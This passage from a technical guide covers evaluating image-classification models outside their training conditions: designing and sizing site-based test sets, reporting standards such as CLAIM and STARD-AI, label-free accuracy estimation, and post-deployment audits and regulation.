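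The ranking by held-out score needs checking when the lead is only a point or two, when the models had different pretraining data, or when they are checkpoints from one training run. It also needs checking when the models have fitted every label in a noisy training set, when the dataset has a known shortcut, or when errors on one group of images matter more than the average error.

This check should not use images that a candidate is already known to get wrong. ImageNet-A, one of the test sets Taori and colleagues used, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score near chance on it, and stronger ones improve steeply, so the set exaggerates differences between models about as accurate as ResNet-50. The check should also include a few candidates that scored slightly lower on the held-out images. On Camelyon17, a team that tested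 only its top scorer at the new hospital could have chosen a network no better than chance and never learned that another with the same held-out score reached 95%.

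## How to build and report a test set for the place of use

To find out how a model will do in a particular place, evaluators can test it on labelled images from that place. Noyan calls this the "most critical step" for anyone who has to work with a biased collection. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology*, give detailed advice for microscope slides, and most of it suits other kinds of image too. In outline, the procedure is:

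1. Define the users, places and devices that the test should represent.
2. Write down the rule for choosing sites, times and images before anyone has seen the model's results.
3. Choose the sites and times by that rule and collect the images.
4. Have at least two people label each image without seeing any model's output, and record where they disagree.
5. Remove near-duplicates of training images.
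6. Freeze the images, the labels and the method of scoring.
7. Test the finished model once.
8. Report the result, along with everything the team left out.

### Choosing sites and images

Homeyer and colleagues define a system's target population as all the images it may encounter in its intended use. They advise developers to describe this population before collecting any images, with examples of images that do and don't belong, so that people reject unsuitable ones consistently.

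Suppose an app diagnoses maize leaves for farmers in one district. Its target population is the leaves those farmers would photograph, mostly ones that worry them, rather than all the maize leaves in the district. Evaluators could draw 80 farms at random from a register, visit them on random days across the season, and ask each farmer to use their own phone to photograph 20 leaves they want checked. Visiting only farms near the main road would be cheaper, but those farms may differ from the others in soil, maize varieties and phones.

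For a test set in a hospital, Homeyer and colleagues suggest taking every case from a fixed period, such as a year, including those with flaws or unusual features that the system is meant to handle. The images should come from the point in the workflow where the system would be used, after any quality check that staff already make. They prefer new images to archived ones, because archives were usually assembled for some other purpose.

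Noyan recommends listing the sources of irrelevant variation before collecting data, then controlling or randomising each one. In a test set for the place of use, this applies to variation that the evaluators introduce. If one assistant photographs sick plants and another photographs healthy ones, their photographic habits will correlate with the label. Assigning assistants to farms at random prevents this. But if disease is more common in wet weather, the test set should keep that link, because users will encounter it.

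Filtering the photographs can also introduce bias. Engstrom and colleagues found that noisy ratings had made ImageNetV2 harder than intended, and they recommend building a statistical model of the collection process. Teams that must filter should also set aside some ratings that are not used to select photographs, and use them to check the result.

### Labelling, duplicates and freezing

For the maize app, a plant pathologist examining the plant or a laboratory test would give a better label than someone looking at the photograph. When experts must judge the image, Homeyer and colleagues recommend using several observers from different institutions and recording the reason for any disagreement that remains after discussion. They allow software that speeds up annotation but warn that it can introduce biases. Labellers who see the tested model's answer may lean towards it, which would raise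 the model's score.

Simple agreement between labellers can look better than it is. If two people each call 90% of leaves healthy and choose those leaves at random, they will still agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

With 91% agreement, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Keeping each person's original label also lets the team score the model separately on the images everyone agreed on.

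Teams that hire labellers online can mix in images with known answers. Engstrom and colleagues included six pictures in each grid of 48 that did not show the object workers were asked to find. They flagged a grid if the worker ticked more than one of these six, or fewer than six pictures in total. In a cleaned version of their data, they dropped workers with at least 30% of their grids flagged, which removed about 10% of the answers.

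A photograph taken after the model's training ended cannot be in its training data. For older photographs, evaluators can check for this by comparing image fingerprints, as Asif and colleagues did for maize, but only if they have access to the training images. They should also leave out photographs from any farm that supplied training images, for the same reason that camera-trap researchers split a collection by camera.

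The team can freeze the set by computing a hash, a short code that changes if any file changes. If the team publishes the hash and the sampling rule before the test, it can later prove that it altered nothing, without showing anyone the images. Homeyer and colleagues recommend that test sets ideally stay unpublished and that an independent body run the evaluation. If the images have to be public, a ban on training with them and markings like ObjectNet's red borders offer some protection. If developers use the result to improve the model, the next version needs new test images, so it helps to hold some sites back from the start.

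### How many images, and from how many sites

For independent images, an expected accuracy *p* and a margin of error *m*, the number needed for a 95% confidence interval is about:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

With an expected accuracy of 85% and a margin of three points, the test set needs 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0009, or about 545 images. If accuracy turns out to be 70%, the same 545 images give a margin of nearly four points. A team with no idea what accuracy to expect can plan for 50%, which requires the most images, 1,068.

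Images from one site are not independent, because they share a camera, a photographer, lighting and often the same disease. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, uses a correction that Kish published in 1965 for surveys:

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*B* − 1)

Here *B* is the number of images per site, and *ρ* is the within-site correlation, the share of the total variation in right and wrong answers that comes from differences between sites. The design effect is the factor by which the required number of images grows. With 20 images per site and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.9. The team then needs about 1,580 images from about 80 sites. Other ways to reach the same three-point margin are:

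| Images per site | Design effect | Sites needed | Total images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 545 | 545 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 153 | 765 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 104 | 1,040 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 79 | 1,580 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 65 | 3,250 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 60 | 6,000 |

Going from 20 to 100 images per site nearly quadruples the labelling but saves only 19 sites. The reason is clearer when the variance of the overall score is written in terms of the number of sites, *k*:

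variance = *p*(1 − *p*) / *k* × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*B*)

Collecting more images per site shrinks the second term in the brackets, which reflects chance in which images were taken, but doesn't affect *ρ*, which reflects chance in which sites the team drew. Even with unlimited images per site, this example needs 55 sites.

If visiting a site costs *c* times as much as taking and labelling one image, the cheapest design takes √(*c*(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*) images per site, where *ρ* is the within-site correlation. If *ρ* is 0.1 and a visit costs as much as 45 images, that is about 20.

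At 85% accuracy, even a correlation of 0.1 means that the sites' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The correlation also depends on the model. In Fergus's test of camera-trap models on African wildlife, the confidence intervals imply a design effect of about 4 for DeepFaune-SSA and 21 for SpeciesNet on the same images. A pilot at about ten sites gives a rough estimate of the correlation for planning.

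With few sites, the team has little information about how much sites differ, so the interval needs a further correction. The team replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from the t distribution, which widens the interval by less than 2% for 80 sites but by 42% for five. Anglin tested the correction in simulations of texts written by different people, which are grouped by writer just as images are grouped by site. With 20 people, about 30 texts each and a correlation of about 0.1, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value 93.0% of the time when adjusted only for the design effect, and 94.7% of the time with the further correction.

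Homeyer and colleagues report that test sets in pathology studies typically had thousands of slides but came from fewer than five sites. If the correlation within sites were also 0.1 in these studies, a test set from four sites would have a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points at 85% accuracy, or at least 18 with the correction for few sites, no matter how many slides it had.

A hospital that is testing a model only for its own use isn't drawing conclusions about other hospitals, so the number of sites matters less. It should count patients instead, and still include images from different days and machines.

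Recall depends only on the positive cases. Anglin calculates that 145 positive cases are enough to estimate a recall of 90% to within five points. If one photographed leaf in ten is diseased, the team needs 1,450 independent photographs. It also needs enough photographs of each condition it wants to report separately, such as dusk.

Macro-F1 and similar scores have no such simple formula. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) studied confidence intervals across 24 medical imaging tasks and found that a reliable interval can require anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand cases. Scores averaged over classes needed more cases than pooled scores, and most of the unreliable intervals in classification came from test sets with classes of very unequal size.

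### What to report beside the held-out score

This is how the results for the maize app might look, with invented numbers:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on 10,000 held-out images | 97.0% (95% interval 96.7% to 97.3%) |
| Photographs from 80 farms | 1,600 |
| Photographs the app refused | 64 (4.0%) |
| Accuracy on the other 1,536 | 85.0% (82.0% to 88.0%) |
| Correct results as a share of all 1,600 | 81.6% |
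| Accuracy gap | 12.0 points (9.0 to 15.0) |
| Spread of true accuracy between farms (standard deviation) | 11 points |
| Five lowest-scoring farms, first visit | 52% |
| The same five farms, second visit | 62% |
| Matched reference model, same 1,536 photographs | 91.0% |

The two test sets are independent, so the margin of error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, √(3.0² + 0.3²), or about 3.0 points. Nearly all of it comes from the new set, so adding more held-out images would hardly reduce it. The table includes the refused photographs because refusing difficult images, as happened in the Thai eye clinics, can raise a model's accuracy.

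When a score has no simple formula for its interval, a team can use the bootstrap. The team draws sites at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the test set contains, then recalculates the score. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) draws patients instead of sites, using 2,000 samples and keeping all the images of each patient drawn. Drawing single images would ignore the correlation between images of the same patient, and André and colleagues warn that this generally makes intervals too narrow.

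Resampling whole groups can still understate the uncertainty when there are few groups. In Anglin's simulation with 30 texts per person, intervals from the ordinary version of this method contained the true value less than 90% of the time when there were fewer than 20 people. A more cautious version also resamples the texts within each person and adds one imaginary person with one right and one wrong answer. With 20 people, its intervals contained the true value 94.7% of the time.

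Some sites will score badly by chance, so results by site need to be interpreted with care. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) points out that sampling variation alone produces a gap between the best and worst groups, even when the model does equally well on all of them. Suppose the app is 85% accurate at each of 80 farms, and each farm supplies 20 photographs. The lowest-scoring farm would typically score about 65%, and about three farms would score 100%.

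A better summary is the standard deviation of the farms' true accuracies. If the farms' scores have a standard deviation of 13.6 points, and chance with about 20 photographs per farm accounts for 7.6, the true standard deviation is √(13.6² − 7.6²), or about 11 points. To find out whether particular farms really are worse, the team needs new photographs from them. In the invented results, the five lowest farms rose from 52% to 62% on a second visit, so their first scores were partly bad luck, but they are still far below average.

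Once the team has the main result, it can build the matched reference model by adapting a copy of the model to photographs from half of the farms, testing it on the other half, and then swapping the halves. In the example, local training recovers 6 of the 12 points. The reference model would probably be stronger if it had more than about 800 photographs to learn from, so the shift may well account for more than 6 points. If local training had not helped, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the photographs could have been either too difficult or too few.

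### Objections to self-made test sets

A test set of 100 photographs, each from a different farm, can be large enough to show a drop in accuracy, though developers whose model does badly may say it is too small. At 85% accuracy, the margin of error is about seven points, which is enough to rule out the 97% from the held-out set. The margin of error shows how much the team can conclude, but calculating it cannot make up for missing cases. If the set contains ten leaves with a rare disease and the model gets all ten right, its true recall for that disease could still be as low as 72%.

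Another complaint is that the evaluators chose hard images. The best defence is to publish the sampling rule before the test and report a count of every exclusion, which also guards against vendors who choose easy images. Even a fair sample of field photographs may well be harder than the original test set, and a sampling rule cannot show whether it is. A matched reference model can help to check this, as can asking experts to diagnose from the photographs alone. If the experts reach only 88%, the photographs may not contain enough information for a model to do much better.

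The new labels may also follow different definitions from the old ones, as when the ecologists label an empty frame with the animal that has just left. The team can check by having its labellers relabel a random sample of the original held-out images. If they disagree with the old labels on 4% of the images, switching definitions can change the model's held-out score by at most about four points, subject to sampling error. Relabelling measures how often the labels disagree, but not which definition is right. That choice depends on what the users need, and sometimes only a laboratory test can settle it.

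Finally, a self-made test set has its own biases. These usually do less harm than biases in a training set, since a model can't learn shortcuts from images it never trained on. It can still benefit from a shortcut that both sets share, such as healthy leaves on plain paper and diseased ones in the field. To check for such shortcuts, Homeyer and colleagues suggest removing the relevant information from the images and training a trivial model on what remains, much as Noyan did with eight background pixels. In a set from the place of use, though, any correlation this model finds may also hold in real use.

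The greater danger is an unrepresentative sample. Evaluators can compare the farms they visited with the district's records on size, crop variety and location, and give more weight to the kinds of farm they visited too rarely. They cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded or for farms that refused to take part. A second test set made by a different team would show how much the result depends on who collected the images.

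### What the medical reporting guidelines require

*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) lists 44 items for reporting medical AI studies, agreed on by a panel of physicians, AI scientists, journal editors and statisticians. Item 33 covers external testing, CLAIM's preferred term for external validation. Authors should describe the external data and explain any differences in its structure or annotations. If they did no external testing, they should "note and justify this limitation", so a study can comply with CLAIM without testing the model anywhere new.

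Other CLAIM items match much of the procedure above. Authors should state whether they took a consecutive, random or convenience sample, who labelled the images, how they resolved disagreements and how they chose the size of the test set. No patient should have images in both the training and the test set. The results should include confidence intervals, the numbers of patients or images excluded, and the groups on which the model did best and worst. Authors should also report performance on every dataset, which lets readers calculate the accuracy gap. But CLAIM sets no minimum number of sites and does not call for a matched reference model.

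A study can therefore score high on CLAIM without testing its model on external data. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of models that detect disease around dental implants, found that the studies met 67.5% to 82.5% of the CLAIM items. None tested its model on external data, and only one justified its sample size. Tejani and colleagues note that CLAIM was never meant as a scoring system, though some researchers use it as one.

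STARD-AI is newer and covers studies that measure the accuracy of diagnostic AI, whether or not it uses images. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published it as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. The plan for it, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, explains that researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms without AI-specific reporting guidance, which made studies hard to judge and compare. Like CLAIM, STARD-AI is a reporting standard, and even a complete report of a study at one hospital provides evidence only about that hospital. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* cautions that reporting guidelines and tools for judging a study's methods are not interchangeable.

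Regulators can require more than what is on a checklist. According to Homeyer and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects AI software that helps pathologists read slides to be tested on data from multiple clinical sites, slide scanners and operators, with separate results for relevant groups. Yet they add that companies had evaluated many FDA-approved AI devices at only a few sites.

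## Checking accuracy after deployment

A test at the place of use measures accuracy for the weeks when the team took its photographs. Accuracy can fall later as farmers buy new phones, clinics hire new staff and diseases reach new fields. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists similar causes of decline for medical devices, including changes in patients, clinical practice and input data. It adds that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change.

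A drop in accuracy is hard to notice because correct labels often arrive late or never. A farmer who sprays a healthy field may never learn that the app was wrong. In the British breast-screening study, counting the cancers that readers had missed took 39 months of records. The labels that do arrive can also mislead. Doctors mostly biopsy patients they already suspect of having a disease, so a model's false alarms are discovered sooner than the cases it missed.

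### A classifier tested again after 34 months

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, tested models nearly three years after recording their training data. The models use magnetic field measurements from a smartphone, rather than images, to predict which stretch of mine gallery a person is walking through, and usually the direction. The field varies from place to place because ore in the rock distorts it. The study took place in a historic German silver mine and used 95 labels, most of them for stretches of about 25 metres.

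The protocol has four stages:

1. Random split: test on parts of the same recordings that supplied the training data.
2. New device: test on a phone that supplied no training data.
3. New person: test on recordings by someone absent from the training data, made with a phone that is also new to the model.
4. Later recordings: test the unchanged models 34 months later, with the same held-out person and a phone that was not on sale when training took place.

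Platte and colleagues trained 112 configurations under each of the first three stages and scored them by macro precision, the unweighted average of precision over the labels. The median score was 99.2% on the random split, 79.7% on a new device and 53.2% with a new person.

The random split, like a camera-trap collection split frame by frame, puts nearly identical examples in both the training and test sets. The models take overlapping windows of the signal as input, and in a typical setting neighbouring windows share 99.86% of their measurements. The random split was also a poor guide for choosing a configuration. With 16 configurations that failed at every stage excluded, its ranking had almost no correlation with the rankings on a new device or a new person, though those two rankings correlated well with each other (0.82). Platte and colleagues therefore report the random-split score only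 as an upper limit.

### The rule for passing a stage

Training involves chance, so two runs with the same settings and data can produce different models. Platte and colleagues repeat the training many times and take the 5% quantile, the score that 95% of the runs exceed. A stage is passed if this quantile is more than *k* times the score expected from guessing. The user chooses *k*, and the study tried 5 and 10. These are the results for the silver mine:

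| Stage | Training runs | Median | 5% quantile | Ten times chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New device | 299 | 95.3% | 94.9% | 10.5% |
| New person | 71 | 66.6% | 65.4% | 10.5% |
| 34 months later | 71 | 43.0% | 41.6% | 23.8% |

The threshold is higher in the last row because the team could reach only 42 of the 95 labelled locations, which makes guessing easier. The last stage also limits the share of answers that name one of the other 53 locations. Guessing would put 55.8% of answers there, and the limit is half of that, 27.9%. In 95% of the runs, the share was below 19.1%. Without this limit, a model could look better than it is. One version had a precision of 35.5% on the 42 locations while giving about 41% of its answers to the other 53.

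The model passed every stage after the random split, including the device and person stages in a second mine. But the rule is lenient. At 41.6% precision, a named location is wrong more often than right, which would be little help to a rescue team. The rule also fails for classifiers with few labels. If the only labels are "healthy" and "diseased", chance is 50%, and no model can score the required five times that. In both cases, a minimum score based on what users need would be more useful.

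The 5% quantile of scores across training runs can reveal failed runs that are not apparent from the mean. In one configuration, 34 of 77 runs failed to learn and scored almost zero. The mean was still 32.5%, about 30 times chance, while the 5% quantile was below chance. The quantile matters most to a team that plans to retrain its model regularly, because a team with one finished model can test that model directly.

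### What carries over to images

The size of these losses does not carry over to vision models, because a phone's magnetic sensor and a camera fail in different ways. The figures are rough even for the mine, since two people took part at each site and the later test consisted of two walks. Platte and colleagues give a 95% interval of 35% to 51% for the models in the last row, allowing for which 42 locations were within reach. That interval is far wider than the spread between training runs.

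The order of the stages still applies. A maize app's developers could test it on a new type of phone, then with new farmers, then in the next season, without changing the vision model between tests.

Averages can also mislead when they include missing labels. For one version of the classifier, the median score appeared to fall from 65.6% to 18.7% over the 34 months. The 18.7% is an average over all 95 labels, with each of the 53 missing labels counted as zero. The average over the other 42 was 42.2%, so missing labels account for half of the 47-point fall. A camera-trap model's macro-F1 can fall in the same way when some species leave for the winter.

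Real change in the signal accounts for at most the other half of the fall, or 23 points. Some of those 23 points are probably due to labelling error, because the mine's markers were gone and the team had to reconstruct their positions.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

All these tests need labels for the new recordings. A cheaper approach uses the model's own confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen label. Average confidence is a poor estimate of accuracy by itself, since many networks are too confident. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works as follows:

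1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled held-out images.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of held-out images with higher confidence equals that accuracy.
3. Run the model on the new, unlabelled images.
4. Take the share of new images above the threshold as the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a model gets eight of ten held-out images right:

| Images | Confidence | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
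| Held-out | 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.72, 0.60 | 8 of 10 |
| New | 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.78, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58, 0.52 | 6 of 10 |

Eight held-out images and 60% of the new images have confidence above a threshold of 0.75, so the estimated accuracy on the new images is 60%. Using average confidence on the new images as the estimate gives 78%. A third method, difference of confidence, starts with the held-out accuracy of 80% and subtracts the drop in average confidence, from 87.0% to 77.8%, which gives 71%. These three reasonable methods differ by up to 18 points on the same outputs, and finding out which is closest requires labels for the new images.

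ATC does not assume that every image above the threshold is right. Its error is:

estimate − true accuracy = share of images confident but wrong − share unconfident but right

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) estimates a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled images as the share whose confidence is above a threshold. The threshold is set on the held-out images so that the share the model gets wrong with confidence above it equals the share the model gets right with confidence below it. The estimate stays correct as long as these two shares remain equal on the new images. If a shortcut stops working and the model remains confident, the first share grows and the estimate is too high. Garg and colleagues found ATC two to four times as accurate as earlier methods in experiments that included ImageNet and WILDS datasets.

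### Confidence and the variety of answers

A model that labels every leaf "late blight" with 99% confidence has probably failed, despite its high average confidence. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, therefore also measured dispersity, which is how evenly a model's predictions are spread across the labels. They compared twelve measures based on confidence, dispersity or both.

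The most reliable overall was the nuclear norm, which combines the two. It starts from a table of the model's probabilities, with a row for each of *n* images and a column for each of *k* labels. The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how far the rows extend in independent directions. Dividing by √(min(*n*, *k*) × *n*) gives a score of at most 1. With four images and two labels:

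| Model's answers | Average confidence | Nuclear norm score |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, two images for each label | 100% | 1.00 |
| Certain, all four images for one label | 100% | 0.71 |
| Undecided on every image | 50% | 0.50 |

To convert this score into an accuracy, Deng and colleagues apply blur, noise and other changes to labelled test images and fit a line relating the score to accuracy on these altered sets. On altered versions of ImageNet, the line's R², averaged over five networks, was 0.98 for the nuclear norm and 0.86 for ATC. One network accounted for most of the difference. On another group of alterations, which used the depth of the scene, ATC did slightly better.

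For natural shifts, the paper plots results for a few networks but does not give errors in percentage points. With one ImageNet network, the nuclear norm was close to the line for all three versions of ImageNetV2, while ATC deviated from it on ObjectNet and a set of sketches.

They do give figures for a related task, ranking many models on one new test set without labels. These are the rank correlations with the true order:

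| New test set | ATC | Dispersity alone (class entropy) | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| ObjectNet | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.84 | −0.42 | 0.88 |

ATC's near-perfect results may be due largely to the held-out accuracy used to set its threshold. Held-out accuracy alone already ranks models well on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1. It ranks them poorly at the new hospital, and ATC is almost useless there too. The nuclear norm does not use held-out accuracy, which may be why it did better on the slides.

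Dispersity is misleading on iWildCam because a few labels account for most of the images, so a good model should predict those labels most of the time. Deng and colleagues also made unbalanced versions of ImageNet's altered sets. The combined measures became less reliable once the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one, and images from many clinics and nature reserves are far more unbalanced than that. The methods also assume that every image shows one of the model's labels, and they do not work directly for object detectors.

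### Same images, different accuracy

No method of this kind can work in every situation. Suppose an app calls spotted leaves diseased and clean leaves healthy. In the training region, half the leaves are diseased. Spots appear on 90% of the diseased leaves and, because of insect damage, on 30% of the healthy ones. The app is 80% accurate there. In a new region, 360 of 1,000 leaves are spotted. Two explanations fit:

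| Explanation | Spotted leaves that are diseased | Clean leaves that are healthy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots mean the same as before (covariate shift) | 270 of 360 | 560 of 640 | 83% |
| Only 10% of leaves are diseased (label shift) | 90 of 360 | 630 of 640 | 72% |

Under the first explanation, 75% of spotted leaves are diseased, as in the training region. Under the second, diseased leaves and healthy leaves each look as they do in the training region, but disease is rarer. The photographs and the app's outputs can be identical in both cases, so any method that uses only those must give the same estimate for both, and that estimate will be at least 5.5 points off in one of them.

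Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about the shift, finding a classifier's accuracy on new images is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for them. In the leaf example, a second app might differ from the first only in calling spotted leaves healthy. If a method gave the correct accuracy for both apps, the difference between the two accuracies would reveal how many spotted leaves were diseased. Repeating this for other kinds of leaf would reveal the most likely label for each kind, without anyone labelling a leaf.

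Knowledge from outside the images can sometimes show which explanation is correct. If a plant pathologist knows that disease is rare in the new region, the second explanation is more likely.

### Labelling a random sample of live images

A team can measure a deployed model's accuracy directly with an audit. The team draws live images at random, has experts label them without seeing the model's answers, and counts how many answers were right. The sample should include images the system refused, which were a large share of the images in the Thai eye clinics.

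Suppose accuracy was 90% at release and the team wants to notice a fall to 85%. If the team labels 250 independent images a month and accepts a false alarm in one month out of twenty, it has about an 80% chance of noticing the fall in any given month. At two minutes per image, the labelling takes about eight hours a month. Labelling costs much more if each image needs a laboratory test or a panel of specialists.

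| | Estimate from model outputs | Audit of 250 images a month |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Computing time | About eight hours of expert work a month |
| Speed | Hours | Weeks |
| Detects | Lower confidence or an unusual mix of answers | Lower accuracy from any cause |
| Can miss | Confident mistakes and changes in what labels mean | Small or brief drops, and problems with rare classes |

A team can combine the two by watching the model's outputs daily and labelling extra images when they change. It still needs the regular audit, because confident mistakes may not noticeably change the outputs. The audit also shows how far off the accuracy estimate from unlabelled images is, though that error can change when the data shifts again.

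Estimating how many cases of a rare disease a model misses takes a larger audit. Suppose a model flags 500 of 10,000 patients, 400 of them correctly, and experts check 200 of the 9,500 it cleared. If they find no disease, about 1.5% of the cleared patients, or roughly 140 people, could still have it, so the model's recall could be anywhere from 74% to 100%. Checking 2,000 cleared patients and finding no disease would raise the lower figure to about 97%.

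### What regulators ask for

The FDA has so far mostly asked questions about monitoring. In a request for comment open until December 1, 2025, which it said was neither draft nor final guidance, the agency asked what measures people use to track AI devices in practice, how they balance expert review against automated monitoring, and what triggers a closer look. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper seeking views on monitoring generative AI devices after sale.

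The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life. It is marked as nonbinding and not for implementation. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months.

ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced on December 3 that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI is looking for American hospitals to help develop a method. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI advised buyers to work out how they would notice a failure and who has the authority to switch the device off.

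The EU's AI Act goes further, with legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Platte and colleagues point to Article 9, which requires testing against defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds, Article 15, which requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 72, which requires them to monitor the system after sale. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and does not prescribe audits of labelled live images, so providers have to choose a method. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.
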